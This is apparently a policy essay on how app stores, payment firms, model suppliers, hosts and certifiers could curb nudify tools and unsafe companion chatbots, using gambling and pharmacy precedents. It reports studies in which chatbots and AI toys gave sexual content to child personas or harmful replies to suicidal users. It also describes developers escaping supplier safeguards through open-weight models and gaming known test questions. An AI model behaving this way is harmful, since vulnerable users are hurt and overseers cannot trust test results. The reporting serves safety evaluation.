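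The thirty-day rule applies only to a service whose "primary purpose" is to create sexually explicit deepfakes. The operators of most sites in ISD's survey would have trouble denying that this is their purpose. The maker of a face-swap app, however, can say that most customers use it for jokes. The rule would not apply to Mia's makers if their companion app mishandled a suicidal user, because that does not involve deepfakes.

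A plaintiff might try to use California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, against an app store such as Apple's, since the law applies to anyone who makes such a chatbot available. But its duties make sense only for the company that runs the chatbot, so a court would probably hesitate to impose them on Apple.

### San Francisco's letters to Apple and Google

In July 2026 Chiu sent letters accusing Apple and Google of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal deepfakes through 13 apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's. According to TechSpot, he wanted the companies to remove the apps, stop processing payments for their developers and carry out regular reviews to keep replacements out. He gave them 28 days to explain how they would comply.

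The letters relied on the fact that Apple and Google not only listed the apps but also handled their sales and kept a share of the money. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) describes this as an attempt to get around Section 230 by treating the companies as participants in a sale. The letters also said that both companies had known for almost a year about their part in processing illegal purchases, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026). That would mean they had known since around the time the 47 attorneys general wrote to them.

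Google removed all five apps. It told reporters that it had suspended hundreds of others with nudifying features and restricted searches for words such as "nudify". Apple removed three of its eight, began closing their developers' accounts and told four other developers to fix their apps or face removal.

Eight of the 13 apps (62 per cent) therefore disappeared within days. That is only slightly more than the 57 per cent of listings that the two companies removed in January for the watchdog and CNBC, neither of which had the power to impose fines. The letters from the attorneys general in 2025 named no apps and had little visible effect. Giving the companies a list of apps may have mattered more than the legal threat. However, the city also asked for continuing reviews, which the companies may not carry out without such a threat.

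Chiu would face two difficulties in court besides Section 230. The apps advertised themselves mainly as face-swapping tools, so the city might be unable to show that their primary purpose was making sexual deepfakes. It would then have to prove, without the presumption, that Apple and Google knowingly or recklessly helped. The letters and the earlier audits would be useful evidence, but only about the apps they named.

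The size of the threat also depends on what counts as one violation. If each app counts once, the ordinary penalty for all 13 is $325,000, which is negligible for either company, but if each illegal sale counts, the penalty for 10,000 sales would be $250 million. The store might earn less than $2 in commission when a developer charges $6, so a penalty for each sale would give it a strong reason to test an app before selling it.

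The companies' deadline passed in August, and by early December there was no public sign that the city had sued them. The WIRED investigation and other pressure may have contributed as much as San Francisco did to Apple's October rule change. Sherman, whose women's rights group UltraViolet Action campaigns against the apps, calls the new rules "the floor, not the ceiling" and wants state attorneys general to sue the stores. Her group and 54 others had asked for this in May, according to EPIC (2026).

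Sherman cites a $17 billion settlement that state attorneys general reached with Meta in August 2026 as proof of what they can do. It shows that they can win very large sums from a technology company, but the case concerned social media addiction on Meta's own platforms and involved no offshore developer. In November Virginia and Oregon sued Elon Musk's SpaceX over sexualised images made with Grok, again pursuing the company behind the product instead of the stores that offer it.

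### Newer duties in America and Britain

The Take It Down Act gives platforms a narrower and clearer task. They must remove an intimate image posted without consent, including one made with AI, within 48 hours of the victim reporting it. The Federal Trade Commission could enforce this duty from 19 May 2026, and shortly beforehand it wrote to remind Meta, TikTok, Snapchat, X and others of it, according to MyNewsLA, a local news site.

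The duty is easier to obey than a general order to keep bad content out, because a platform does not have to find the images itself or decide whether a whole business is lawful. It still encourages platforms to remove lawful images, since the Act protects them when they do so in good faith. The duty has limited reach over nudify tools. It can get a fake nude removed from the social network where a classmate posted it, but the tool that made the picture may never have displayed it to anyone but the user.

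Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 targets the tool more directly by making it a crime to supply one. The operator is the obvious defendant. To convict an app store that sells the tool or a company that hosts it, prosecutors might have to rely on the general English rule that anyone who knowingly helps commit a crime can also be guilty. They would then have to prove what the company knew, as prosecutors had to in the FedEx case. Police could make that easier by sending the company a letter naming the tool, although Britain has no exact equivalent of California's thirty-day presumption for such tools.

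### A representative inside the European Union

European law can also reach a foreign operator by requiring it to appoint a representative in the EU. Under Article 13 of the Digital Services Act, an online intermediary without an office in the EU must name a legal representative in a member state where it offers its service. Regulators can then deal with the representative instead of writing to an anonymous Gmail address, and the representative can be held liable for the provider's breaches of the Act. EU data protection law also requires many foreign companies that handle Europeans' personal data to appoint a representative, and the AI Act has a similar rule for foreign makers of high-risk AI systems.

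Mia's makers keep their users' conversations, so they almost certainly need a data-protection representative if they sell to Europeans. They are less certain to need one under the Digital Services Act. That Act covers services that carry or store information for their users, such as hosts and social networks, and offering private conversations with a chatbot may not make an app one of these services. A companion app is also unlikely to count as high-risk under the AI Act simply because people confide in it.

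A foreign company's representative cannot always be held liable for what the company does. In *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions*, a London court ruled in 2021 that a man could not sue a data-protection representative for what the foreign company had done with his data. The Digital Services Act does make the representative liable. But even a liable representative cannot rewrite Mia's instructions. It can pass on the regulator's demands, pay a penalty or resign.

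On its own, the duty to appoint an agent mostly identifies operators that were already willing to be found, because an operator that wants to hide can ignore this duty too. The provider of fapello.com, for example, would not tell Ofcom its name, so it would probably not have appointed an agent to receive Ofcom's letters.

Requiring sellers to appoint a representative would work better if app stores and payment companies refused to serve those without one. They could check this in minutes by asking the representative to confirm the appointment, without testing the app's conversations. The Digital Services Act already requires online marketplaces to collect a trader's name, address and proof of identity before the trader can sell to consumers in the EU, so a store could add a question about the representative to a form it already uses.

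A representative that might have to pay for Mia's failings would also have reason to ask for the app's suicide protocol before accepting the job, or to demand a deposit that it would keep if a regulator fined it. The representative would then be a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense, and would be similarly tempted to refuse anyone who looked risky. If it charged $500 a month, Mia's makers could pay out of their $20,000 in sales, but a student whose harmless chatbot earned $300 would have to stop serving Europe or break the law.

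## Can the company that supplies the model enforce safeguards?

The company that runs Mia's model can change how Mia answers, because its machines receive every message and produce every reply. A legal representative in Europe, a bank or an app store doesn't have that control. But the company loses it if Mia's makers switch to an open-weight model, and good ones are now free to download.

### What a supplier can do that a bank cannot

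A model supplier has more ways to enforce safeguards than a bank, which can only keep Mia's makers as customers or drop them. The supplier can train the model to refuse some requests. It can also run a classifier, a smaller program that sorts text into categories such as self-harm or sexual content, and block whatever the classifier flags. It can set conditions for developers, see how each account uses the model and close accounts that break the rules.

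A supplier's changes can take effect very quickly. ISD found more than 428,000 posts on X between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. xAI limited access to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards against undressing people on 14 January. Users still posted more than 33,000 such requests in February and 15,000 in March, but Grok appeared to have stopped fulfilling them, and xAI did not have to find or persuade any of these users.

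The supplier also receives Mia's instructions, which her makers send with every request and no other intermediary sees. It could search automatically for instructions that describe a friend for small children or a girlfriend, then check whether those instructions mention suicide or the user's age, without anyone reading users' conversations. The search would miss developers who left out the revealing words, and some business customers have contracts that stop the supplier from storing their text.

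The supplier usually cannot tell who is typing. Requests arrive from the developers' server under the developers' key, so a child and an adult look the same unless the developers pass on the user's age.

### Which safeguards survive a change of model

Some safeguards belong to the model or its supplier, and others to the application. The difference matters when a developer changes models.

| Safeguard | Who provides it | What happens if Mia's makers change models |
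|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | The company that trained it | The new model's refusals replace them |
| Filter on requests and replies | The model supplier | It disappears unless the new supplier has one |
| Safety rules in Mia's instructions | Mia's makers | They stay, but the new model may follow them less well |
| Helpline message for suicidal users | Usually Mia's makers | It stays if a separate program sends it |
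| Age check at sign-up | Mia's makers | It stays |

When a supplier cuts Mia off, Mia's users lose that supplier's safeguards, and they are worse off if the makers switch to a model with weaker ones. A supplier does more good by threatening to close the account unless the makers add an age check, because the check would stay in place if they later changed models.

A wrapper does not always get the safeguards in the supplier's own app, as the Tokyo developer found with Grok. To protect a wrapper's users, the supplier has to put safeguards in the model itself or in a filter on the connection that developers use.

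Even a well-trained model needs information about who is using it. In November 2026 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of seven talking toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that a $120 toy panda explained how to light a match and listed ten places to look for knives. These answers would be safe for most adults, so there is little reason for a model trained for adults to refuse. The panda and a toy rabbit also gave sexually explicit answers, and their filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

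In March 2026, OpenAI released ready-made safety policies to help developers whose products are used by teenagers. The policies cover subjects such as graphic sexual content, dangerous challenges and romantic role-play. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026), OpenAI called them a starting point and did not guarantee that they would keep teenagers safe. Mia's makers could add them in an afternoon if they chose to.

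### What the suppliers' terms require

The large suppliers have different rules on products for children. OpenAI bars children under 13 from its own chatbot but lets several toy makers use its models. It has said the toy makers are responsible for keeping sexual, violent and self-harm content away from children. Anthropic sets a minimum age of 18 for its chatbot but lets other organisations build products for minors if they add protections such as age checks and content filters. Google forbids developers from using its models in products meant for minors.

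The companies' rules on sexual content also differ. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) banned sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content but did not list romantic companions or erotica for adults as forbidden uses. A new version took effect on 20 November 2026 and, according to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), clarified protections for children and teenagers. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 barred sexually explicit content, including erotic chat between an adult and a chatbot. Google's policy on prohibited uses bars content made for sexual gratification. A nudify tool would break all three companies' rules, but a companion app for adults might break only Anthropic's and Google's.

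These rules have little force if the supplier does not know what a developer is building. In March 2026 PIRG signed up as a developer with five suppliers. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked only for basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how PIRG planned to use the model and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes.

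Suppliers can ask developers for more information. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring a government identity document from organisations that wanted to use some of its most advanced models. An identity check would make it harder for a banned developer to return under another name, but it would not reveal that the developer was making a toy. To find that out, the supplier has to ask about the product and check the answer against the instructions the developer sends to the model.

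Google's ban is not enough on its own. PIRG found at least five AI toys online whose sellers claimed to use Gemini models. Some of those claims may be false, but Google could check them by buying the toys. Child-safety groups also found a plush rabbit, sold for children aged three and over, that could connect to ChatGPT, and OpenAI could check it the same way. The groups counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, so the search would not take long.

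OpenAI's newest check, in force since 20 November 2026, requires resellers (services that give other people direct access to its models) to get the company's approval. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) explains that building a model into an app's own features does not trigger this rule, so Mia's makers would not need approval. The rule could still make it harder for a banned developer to regain access through a reseller. To address a related problem, Microsoft has sued people in several countries who allegedly used stolen customer keys to resell access to its AI services.

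### What happened to FoloToy's teddy bear

The best-known case of a supplier cutting off access involved Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy, a company in Singapore. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Toyland Report 2025* (November 2025) tested Kumma and three other talking toys. The bear used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. When researchers mentioned "kink", it explained sexual fetishes in detail and in one conversation asked which the user would most enjoy exploring. It also said where to find knives, pills and matches when it used a model from Mistral, a French supplier.

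OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days. It told reporters that its ban on exploiting, endangering or sexualising minors applied to every developer and that it monitored for violations, according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. But the consumer group had found the problem first. FoloToy took all its AI toys off sale, reviewed them for what it called a "full week", and started selling them again before the end of the month.

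It is unclear which model the bear used after that. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports that the toy's web portal offered two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1. But eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reports that FoloToy's website said the bear used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by ByteDance. Both could be true, since FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* says its toys do not rely on any single provider by default.

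FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1 in March 2026, when OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access remained revoked. Landymore suggests that FoloToy may have been lying about the model or may have opened an account under another name. It might also have bought access through a reseller. OpenAI declined to clarify, so nobody outside the two companies can tell whether the ban kept FoloToy from using the model.

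The bear became safer. PIRG tested it again soon after the relaunch and found it "better behaved", and in the November 2026 tests it cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long. FoloToy says it tightened the rules in its own online system, which sits between the toy and whichever model answers. Landymore thought most of the improvement probably came from replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1. If FoloToy's rules made the difference, the safeguard should keep working after another change of supplier, but the tests cannot show which explanation is correct.

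No one can say how much OpenAI's suspension contributed, because FoloToy also faced worldwide publicity just before Christmas, and it sells to parents, who have good reason to avoid a toy with that reputation. Alilo, the maker of the toy rabbit, faced similar criticism and promised a "rigorous" review in December 2025. Its rabbit still gave sexually explicit answers a year later, so bad publicity and a promised review were not enough in that case.

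### How an open-weight model removes the supplier

Nudify tools rarely need a supplier such as OpenAI. ISD reports that they typically use open-weight image models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, whose safeguards, if any, the tool's owner can remove.

The company that trains an open-weight model has its best chance to prevent nudify sites from misusing it before release, because it cannot take back copies once people have them. Many image models learned to draw naked bodies from huge collections of pictures scraped from the internet, including pornography. Leaving such pictures out of the training data would make a model less useful to a nudify site.

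People can teach a released model what its maker left out. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small file of adjustments to it. Suppose one part of a model is a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, or 16 million in all. LoRA can represent a change to the whole grid with two narrow grids, one of 4,000 by 8 and the other of 8 by 4,000, which together hold 64,000 numbers, or 0.4 per cent of the original. With so little to train, a user can teach an image model to reproduce a particular person from a handful of photographs.

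Some nudify sites have also become suppliers. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) examined 20 popular sites and found that five advertised a way for their highest-paying customers to connect other software to the service. Somebody could therefore build a new nudify site on top of an existing one without handling a model. Closing one of these five sites might interrupt several others, at least until their owners found a replacement. The researchers did not check that the connections worked.

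There is less evidence about companion apps, and nobody seems to have surveyed which models they use. Talkie runs on its owner's models, and the Tokyo chat app used Grok. An app like Mia could use almost any good model, because friendly conversation does not require the latest one.

Developers would lose little quality by leaving a strict supplier. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that reportedly matched leading American models in tests. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who found K3 about as good at coding as the best public models from early 2026. Ball works for a competitor, so he had no obvious reason to flatter the model. He also called the open approach a risk that makes AI "ungovernable".

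### What it would cost Mia's makers to switch

Suppose each of Mia's 2,000 subscribers sends 30 messages a day, or 1.8 million messages in a 30-day month. Suppliers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. If each request contains 3,000 tokens of instructions and earlier conversation, and each reply contains 150, the model reads 5,400 million tokens a month and writes 270 million. A hosting company that charges 20 cents per million tokens read and 80 cents per million written would bill them:

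5,400 × $0.20 + 270 × $0.80 = $1,296

That is about 6.5 per cent of their $20,000 in monthly sales. If they ran the model themselves on two rented processors at $2.50 an hour each, they would pay $3,600 a month. These prices and message counts are assumptions, but the bill would have to be several times larger to threaten the business.

The programming needed to switch suppliers is usually easy. Many hosting companies accept requests in the same format OpenAI uses, so the developers may only have to change a web address, a key and the name of the model. They would then need to test Mia and adjust her instructions. That might take days, while replacing a lost card account could take weeks.

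The bigger risk is that Mia will sound different. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, many users complained that it was "colder" than the model they were used to. If a tenth of Mia's subscribers left for the same reason, Mia's makers would lose about $1,000 of profit a month. They would probably add a suicide protocol to avoid that loss, but they might not add an age check if many of their customers were children.

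Strict terms can also drive away developers whom a supplier could have influenced. Suppose Mia offers erotic conversation to adults, which is lawful in many countries. If every large supplier refuses her, her makers will use an open-weight model, and no supplier will screen her conversations for children or suicidal users. A supplier that accepted her but required a working age check would keep some control. The supplier would also share the blame if the check failed, which helps explain why some suppliers prefer a complete ban.

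### Whether hosting companies can replace the supplier

An open-weight model still has to run on somebody's machines. If Mia's makers pay a company to run it for them, that company receives every message and could apply the same filters OpenAI does. If they rent only the processors and install the model themselves, the cloud company can't easily see the conversations.

Hosting companies commonly forbid illegal uses and sexual content involving children. It is much harder to tell whether they enforce these rules, because there seems to be no public test like PIRG's of their sign-up checks. Sites that store model files have had trouble with enforcement. For example, users moved thousands of models of real people from Civitai to Hugging Face.

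A company that hosts an open-weight model also has less hold over its customers than OpenAI does. If OpenAI closes Mia's account, her makers have to change models and may lose her familiar manner, but if she runs on an open-weight model, they can move it to another host and she will sound the same. If only one host imposed strict rules, it would mostly lose business to its competitors.

Some open-weight models come with licences that forbid harmful uses. To enforce such a licence, the maker would have to find the operator and sue, perhaps in another country, which is the problem regulators already have.

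### How gambling regulators put pressure on game suppliers

Gambling regulators have had more success with the companies that rent games to online casinos, because some regulators can threaten those companies' licences.

In December 2024 Britain's Gambling Commission began reviewing the licence of Evolution, a Swedish company that streams live card and roulette games, because its games had appeared on sites without a British licence. Evolution said it had cut those sites off. In early 2025 it began limiting its games in regulated European markets to casinos with a local licence. It told investors this had reduced its European revenue, which suggests it had been earning money from unlicensed casinos and gave some of it up.

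Sweden wrote a similar rule into law. Since July 2023, companies that supply gambling software to its licensed casinos have needed their own licence, and they may not supply unlicensed casinos that target Swedish players. Licensed casinos may buy only from licensed suppliers. A supplier that serves the illegal market therefore risks losing its legal customers.

When Australia's regulator wrote to game suppliers instead, just over half co-operated. Such requests have limited effect because a casino can fill its site with games from the suppliers that did not co-operate.

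OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, like Evolution, are large, have lawful customers to protect and can switch off a connection in seconds. But neither Britain nor the United States requires a licence to supply an AI model, so regulators there have no licence to review when a supplier's model is used in an unsafe app. Mia's makers can also replace a model more easily than a casino can replace Evolution's live games, because they can download another model for free, while the casino has to find another company with studios and dealers.

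## How can an intermediary tell whether an AI application behaves safely?

Evolution could decide which casinos to stop supplying by checking whether each had a local licence. A bank or app store that wanted to deal only with safe companion apps would have no comparable list to check. Lists work for casinos and pharmacies because they record facts that usually stay true for months, such as who owns a business and what it may sell. An app like Mia can behave well in one conversation and badly in the next, so somebody has to keep testing it.

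### Looking up a casino

The Gambling Commission's *Register of gambling businesses* gives the legal name, head office, trading names, web addresses and licence status of each company licensed in Britain. The Commission's *What gambling businesses must do* says that licensed companies must link to the register from their sites, and warns that Mastercard, PayPal and Visa may withdraw their services from unlicensed companies. If an unlicensed casino copies a rival's licence details, a bank can discover this in a minute by looking up the casino's web address in the register.

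The web addresses in the register may be wrong, because the companies supply them and the Commission does not guarantee their accuracy. But a bank that finds a mistake can ask the Commission, which knows whom it has licensed.

### Certifying a pharmacy

An American online pharmacy may need a licence in every state where it has customers, so checking one register is not enough. Certifiers do the checking for banks and search engines. Pharmacies use accreditation by NABP, the pharmacy boards' association, to meet the requirements of Google, Bing, Visa and Mastercard, according to NABP's *Healthcare Merchant Accreditation*. NABP also reserves the web-address ending .pharmacy for businesses it has approved.

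NABP's *Eligibility Requirements and Standards* require a pharmacy to hold every licence it needs, sell prescription drugs only on a valid prescription, and publish a street address and phone number. It can't hide who registered its main web address, and its business partners must meet the same standards. It must also buy a .pharmacy address that leads only to the content NABP has reviewed. Accreditation costs $1,075 a year and the address typically another $1,000, according to NABP's *How much does Healthcare Merchant Accreditation cost?*

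NABP's *Healthcare Merchant Accreditation Terms and Conditions* allow it to inspect a pharmacy at any time, at the pharmacy's expense. The pharmacy has 30 days to report a change of owner, products or important website content. NABP does not guarantee that the businesses it accredits obey the law.

LegitScript, the company Google hired to apply its advertising ban, charges $975 to apply and $2,150 a year for each website, according to its *Healthcare Certification FAQs*. It monitors pharmacies after certifying them, and its seal displays the current date to show that the certificate is still valid. It also offers a probationary certificate to businesses that have broken the rules but now comply. These businesses pay a higher annual fee because LegitScript monitors them more closely, according to its *Healthcare Certification*.

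Both organisations have gaps in their lists. *Multifactor Quality and Safety Analysis of Antimicrobial Drugs Sold by Online Pharmacies* checked 109 web addresses and found that LegitScript had no information on 17 per cent and NABP had none on 24 per cent. Certifiers can also turn away businesses that have done nothing wrong. In *Online Pharmacy Accreditation* (2021), a trade group for pharmacies that mix drugs to order complained that NABP could reject an applicant over an inspector's list of concerns, even though NABP had acknowledged that such a list was not a finding of lawbreaking.

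### The foreign pharmacies left outside

Critics also accuse the certifiers of shutting out safe foreign pharmacies. Under LegitScript's *Healthcare Certification Standards*, a pharmacy must usually be based in the country it ships to, which excludes most Canadian pharmacies that sell to Americans. American regulators consider nearly all such imports illegal, so a Canadian pharmacy can be denied certification even if its drugs are genuine.

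The drugs are often genuine and much cheaper. *In Whom We Trust* (Bate, Jin and Mathur, 2012) tested 328 samples of five brand-name drugs bought from websites. The only fakes were eight samples of Viagra, all from sites without any certificate.

PharmacyChecker, which compares drug prices and certifies foreign pharmacies, sued LegitScript, NABP and others, alleging that they had blacklisted it. Bona Law, which represents PharmacyChecker, says the defendants used deals with companies such as Google and Microsoft to hide information about cheaper, safe drugs. A New York judge threw out the claims against the pharmacy associations in 2023, according to Law360's *PharmacyChecker.com LLC v. LegitScript LLC*. The case against LegitScript continued in Oregon, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene in October 2025. By January 2026 the Oregon court had not decided whether any blacklisting took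 place.

A rule requiring AI developers to have a local office would be easy to apply, because a bank could check a companion app's maker in minutes. But it would exclude a careful foreign developer and admit a careless local one. To avoid this, a certifier would have to examine how the app behaves.

### How many conversations a tester needs

Suppose Mia gives a dangerous answer in 1 per cent of conversations with suicidal users. A tester who has one such conversation has a 99 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The chance of seeing nothing wrong in two is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent. If *p* is the failure rate and *n* the number of tests, the chance of missing the problem every time is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs to bring this down to 5 per cent:

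*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

| Share of relevant conversations that go wrong | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers are valid only if every test has the same chance of failure, one result does not affect another, and the tests resemble real users' conversations. Sending one script 299 times mostly shows how Mia answers that script. Twenty messages in one chat are not 20 independent tests, because each reply depends on the earlier messages.

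The formula also holds only if the tester recognises every failure. If a tester, or a program marking the transcripts, detects only 80 per cent of failures, the number of tests needed rises from 299 to 373. A program can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly marks 1 per cent of good conversations as failures, it would report about three failures in 299 tests of an app that never fails, so a person has to check whatever it flags.

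An app that passes all 299 tests could still fail sometimes, and this matters more if the app has many users. Suppose one user in 50 mentions suicide in a given month. Mia's 2,000 subscribers would have 40 such conversations a month, and a 1 per cent failure rate would produce about five dangerous ones a year. At the same rate, Talkie, with about 11 million users, would have 220,000 such conversations and about 2,200 dangerous ones a month. A stricter standard for the larger app would be reasonable.

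Requiring a perfect score would also reject some good apps. Even with a failure rate of only 0.1 per cent, Mia would have a 26 per cent chance of failing at least one of the 299 tests. But an app with a 1 per cent failure rate would have a 5 per cent chance of passing them all, and about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once if its makers could apply ten times. NABP makes rejected pharmacies wait a year before they reapply, and an AI certifier would need a similar limit.

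The count of clean tests starts again whenever the app changes. If Mia's makers switch models or change the app's instructions after 299 clean tests, those tests apply only to the earlier version. If they changed it every week, a certifier would need 299 tests to examine each version fully, or 15,548 a year. NABP's 30 days for reporting changes would be far too long for an app that can change several times in that period.

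### What recent tests found

Many companion apps fail so often that a tester can notice within a few conversations. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants. One researcher posed as a teenager who was suicidal, had been sexually assaulted or was using drugs. Two paediatricians scored the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

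*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison. The researchers, from Singapore's media regulator and the safety organisation FAR.AI, had a program play six invented people, including a teenager and an elderly widow. In the first set of conversations each person only thought about suicide, and in the second each had a plan. The researchers tested Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general assistants through their public websites and apps. They collected 960 conversations of 20 exchanges each, 120 for each chatbot or character. Another AI model checked the replies for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as supplying methods or discouraging professional help.

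| Result | Companion apps | General assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Brewster and colleagues: appropriate response | 10 of 45 (22%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| Brewster and colleagues: referral to a specific source of help | 5 of 45 (11%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |
| Liao and colleagues: conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour | 77% to 93% | 10% to 83% |

The range for general assistants is wide because Grok 4.3 did about as badly as the companion apps. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, 10 per cent, but 47 per cent of its conversations contained at least one reply marked as harmful. At that rate, five tests would almost certainly find a fault even in the best chatbot in the study. A certifier therefore has to decide which faults matter before counting them.

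Some of these failures may be mistakes by the marking program, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which also marked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but that doesn't mean they would agree with the program's marks. These problems could change the ranking of the better assistants, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between those assistants and the companion apps, especially as doctors had found a similar gap a year earlier.

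The results also show why testing one scenario is not enough. When the invented user moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, GPT-5.5's rate of serious failure fell from 23 to 10 per cent, while Grok's rose from 65 to 100 per cent. Grok recognised the danger in 85 per cent of all its conversations but often answered harmfully. A test that only checked whether a chatbot noticed the crisis would have missed those harmful answers.

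Smaller studies found similar results. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers and asked ten therapy and companion bots to approve harmful plans. The bots agreed about a third of the time. Three supported a girl's wish to join her AI friends "in eternity", apparently without realising that she meant suicide. Pichowicz and colleagues sent messages to 29 chatbot apps from an invented user at rising risk of suicide. None responded adequately and 48 per cent failed completely, according to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a research review.

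Such results can go out of date. Another review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, reports that newer chatbots respond much better than earlier ones when a young person says something explicit, such as "I want to end it," but still have more trouble with hints. If a certifier tested only explicit phrases, an app could pass and still fail teenagers who only hint at suicidal thoughts.

### Safeguards that are quicker to check

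Some safeguards, such as age checks, give nearly the same result every time, so a tester needs only a few attempts. Four of the ten bots Clark tested asked users to confirm that they were over 18, then kept talking after the user claimed to be much younger. Brewster and colleagues found that only 5 of the 15 companion chatbots had any age check, even counting those that asked users to type in a date of birth.

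It takes longer to find out whether the app changes its behaviour after a user says they are a child. One young person quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) described telling a chatbot "I was underage" during role-play, after which it continued with sexual language. A single account doesn't show how often this happens, so a certifier would have to repeat the conversation many times to estimate a failure rate.

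Testing whether an app allows the use of a real person's likeness is easier, because the tester can try to upload a photograph. Researchers at the University of Washington and Georgetown University closely reviewed 30 companion apps, and Indicator reported that 14 of them accepted an image of a real person as the basis for a character. Three let users upload a recorded voice. Nine of the 30 could generate explicit images, but Indicator did not report how many of those also accepted photographs.

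A certifier could therefore verify the owner's name, the age check and the photo upload in an afternoon, and save the large samples for testing how the application responds to suicidal users and to sexual role-play with children.

### What a certificate for companion apps could require

Clark calls for therapy chatbots to be certified. To qualify, they would have to disclose that they are AI, encourage users to spend time with real people, and identify and refer anyone they cannot safely help. No bank, app store or search engine appears to require such a certificate yet, but researchers have built some of the tests that certification would need. One is VERA-MH, a free, published test of mental-health chatbots. Its automated marker agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another, according to figures in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026).

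A full scheme would first need a person or company to take responsibility for the app. Mia's makers would give the certifier their legal names, an address and a list of their other apps. The certifier would refuse anyone who stayed anonymous, as NABP and LegitScript do.

The certifier would publish its standards, its marking rules and each app's results, so that developers would know what to fix and outsiders could challenge its decisions. It would need to keep the test conversations secret and replace them often. Otherwise Mia's makers could write good answers to the known questions and change nothing else.

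Testers would use ordinary accounts that the developers could not recognise as test accounts, and pay for subscriptions where necessary. Liao and colleagues have shown that outsiders can run hundreds of tests without the companies' help. Tests must also cover the finished apps, because testing a model alone misses what a developer adds to it. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes 810 simulated conversations with nine models, all held directly with the models rather than through a companion app.

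After a first round of 299 tests, the certifier could run ten more each week. If an update raised Mia's failure rate from 1 to 20 per cent, ten tests would have an 89 per cent chance of catching at least one failure that week. If the rate rose only to 2 per cent, the chance would be 18 per cent, so small changes could go unnoticed for months.

The model supplier could tell the certifier whenever Mia's instructions or model changed, without revealing the instructions. That would not work if Mia's makers ran an open-weight model on machines they rented, and the certifier would then have to rely on the covert tests.

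Mia's makers would also have to report serious incidents, such as a user's suicide attempt after a harmful conversation. Parents and users could report them too, which would make it harder for the makers to hide one. The certifier would then need to act faster than NABP, which normally sends two notices before it withdraws accreditation for breaking its standards, and gives the pharmacy 21 days to answer each. An app that encourages children to harm themselves should lose its certificate at once, though its makers could appeal afterwards and regain the certificate once new tests show that the problem is gone.

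### What it would cost a small developer

Mia's makers would pay $3,125 in the first year at LegitScript's prices. Having a trained reviewer also read all 299 initial conversations and ten more each week, or 819 in a year, would add about $4,100 at five minutes per conversation and $60 an hour.

The total of roughly $7,200 is 3 per cent of Mia's $240,000 in yearly sales and twice what a student with a $300-a-month chatbot earns in a year. The $7,200 pays for testing only one safeguard at the 1 per cent standard. Automated marking would cut the bill, since the reviewer would have to read only the flagged conversations and a sample of the rest.

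Fees could rise with an app's revenue, so that a large company like MiniMax paid for most of the system. A certifier could also require only a few dozen tests for the smallest apps, since an app with few users harms fewer people at the same failure rate. Those tests would miss rare failures but catch an app that mishandled one suicidal user in ten.

### Who pays the certifier

A certifier that depends on fees from developers has a reason to pass their applications. LegitScript alleges that most of PharmacyChecker's revenue between 2015 and 2021 came from the pharmacies it accredited, and that these pharmacies also bid for the top places on its price-comparison site. In *Opinion and Order*, Simon (2026) repeated these claims without deciding whether they were true, as judges do at that stage of a case. A conflict of interest does not prove that a certificate is worthless, since the test purchases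 showed that the drugs from such pharmacies were genuine.

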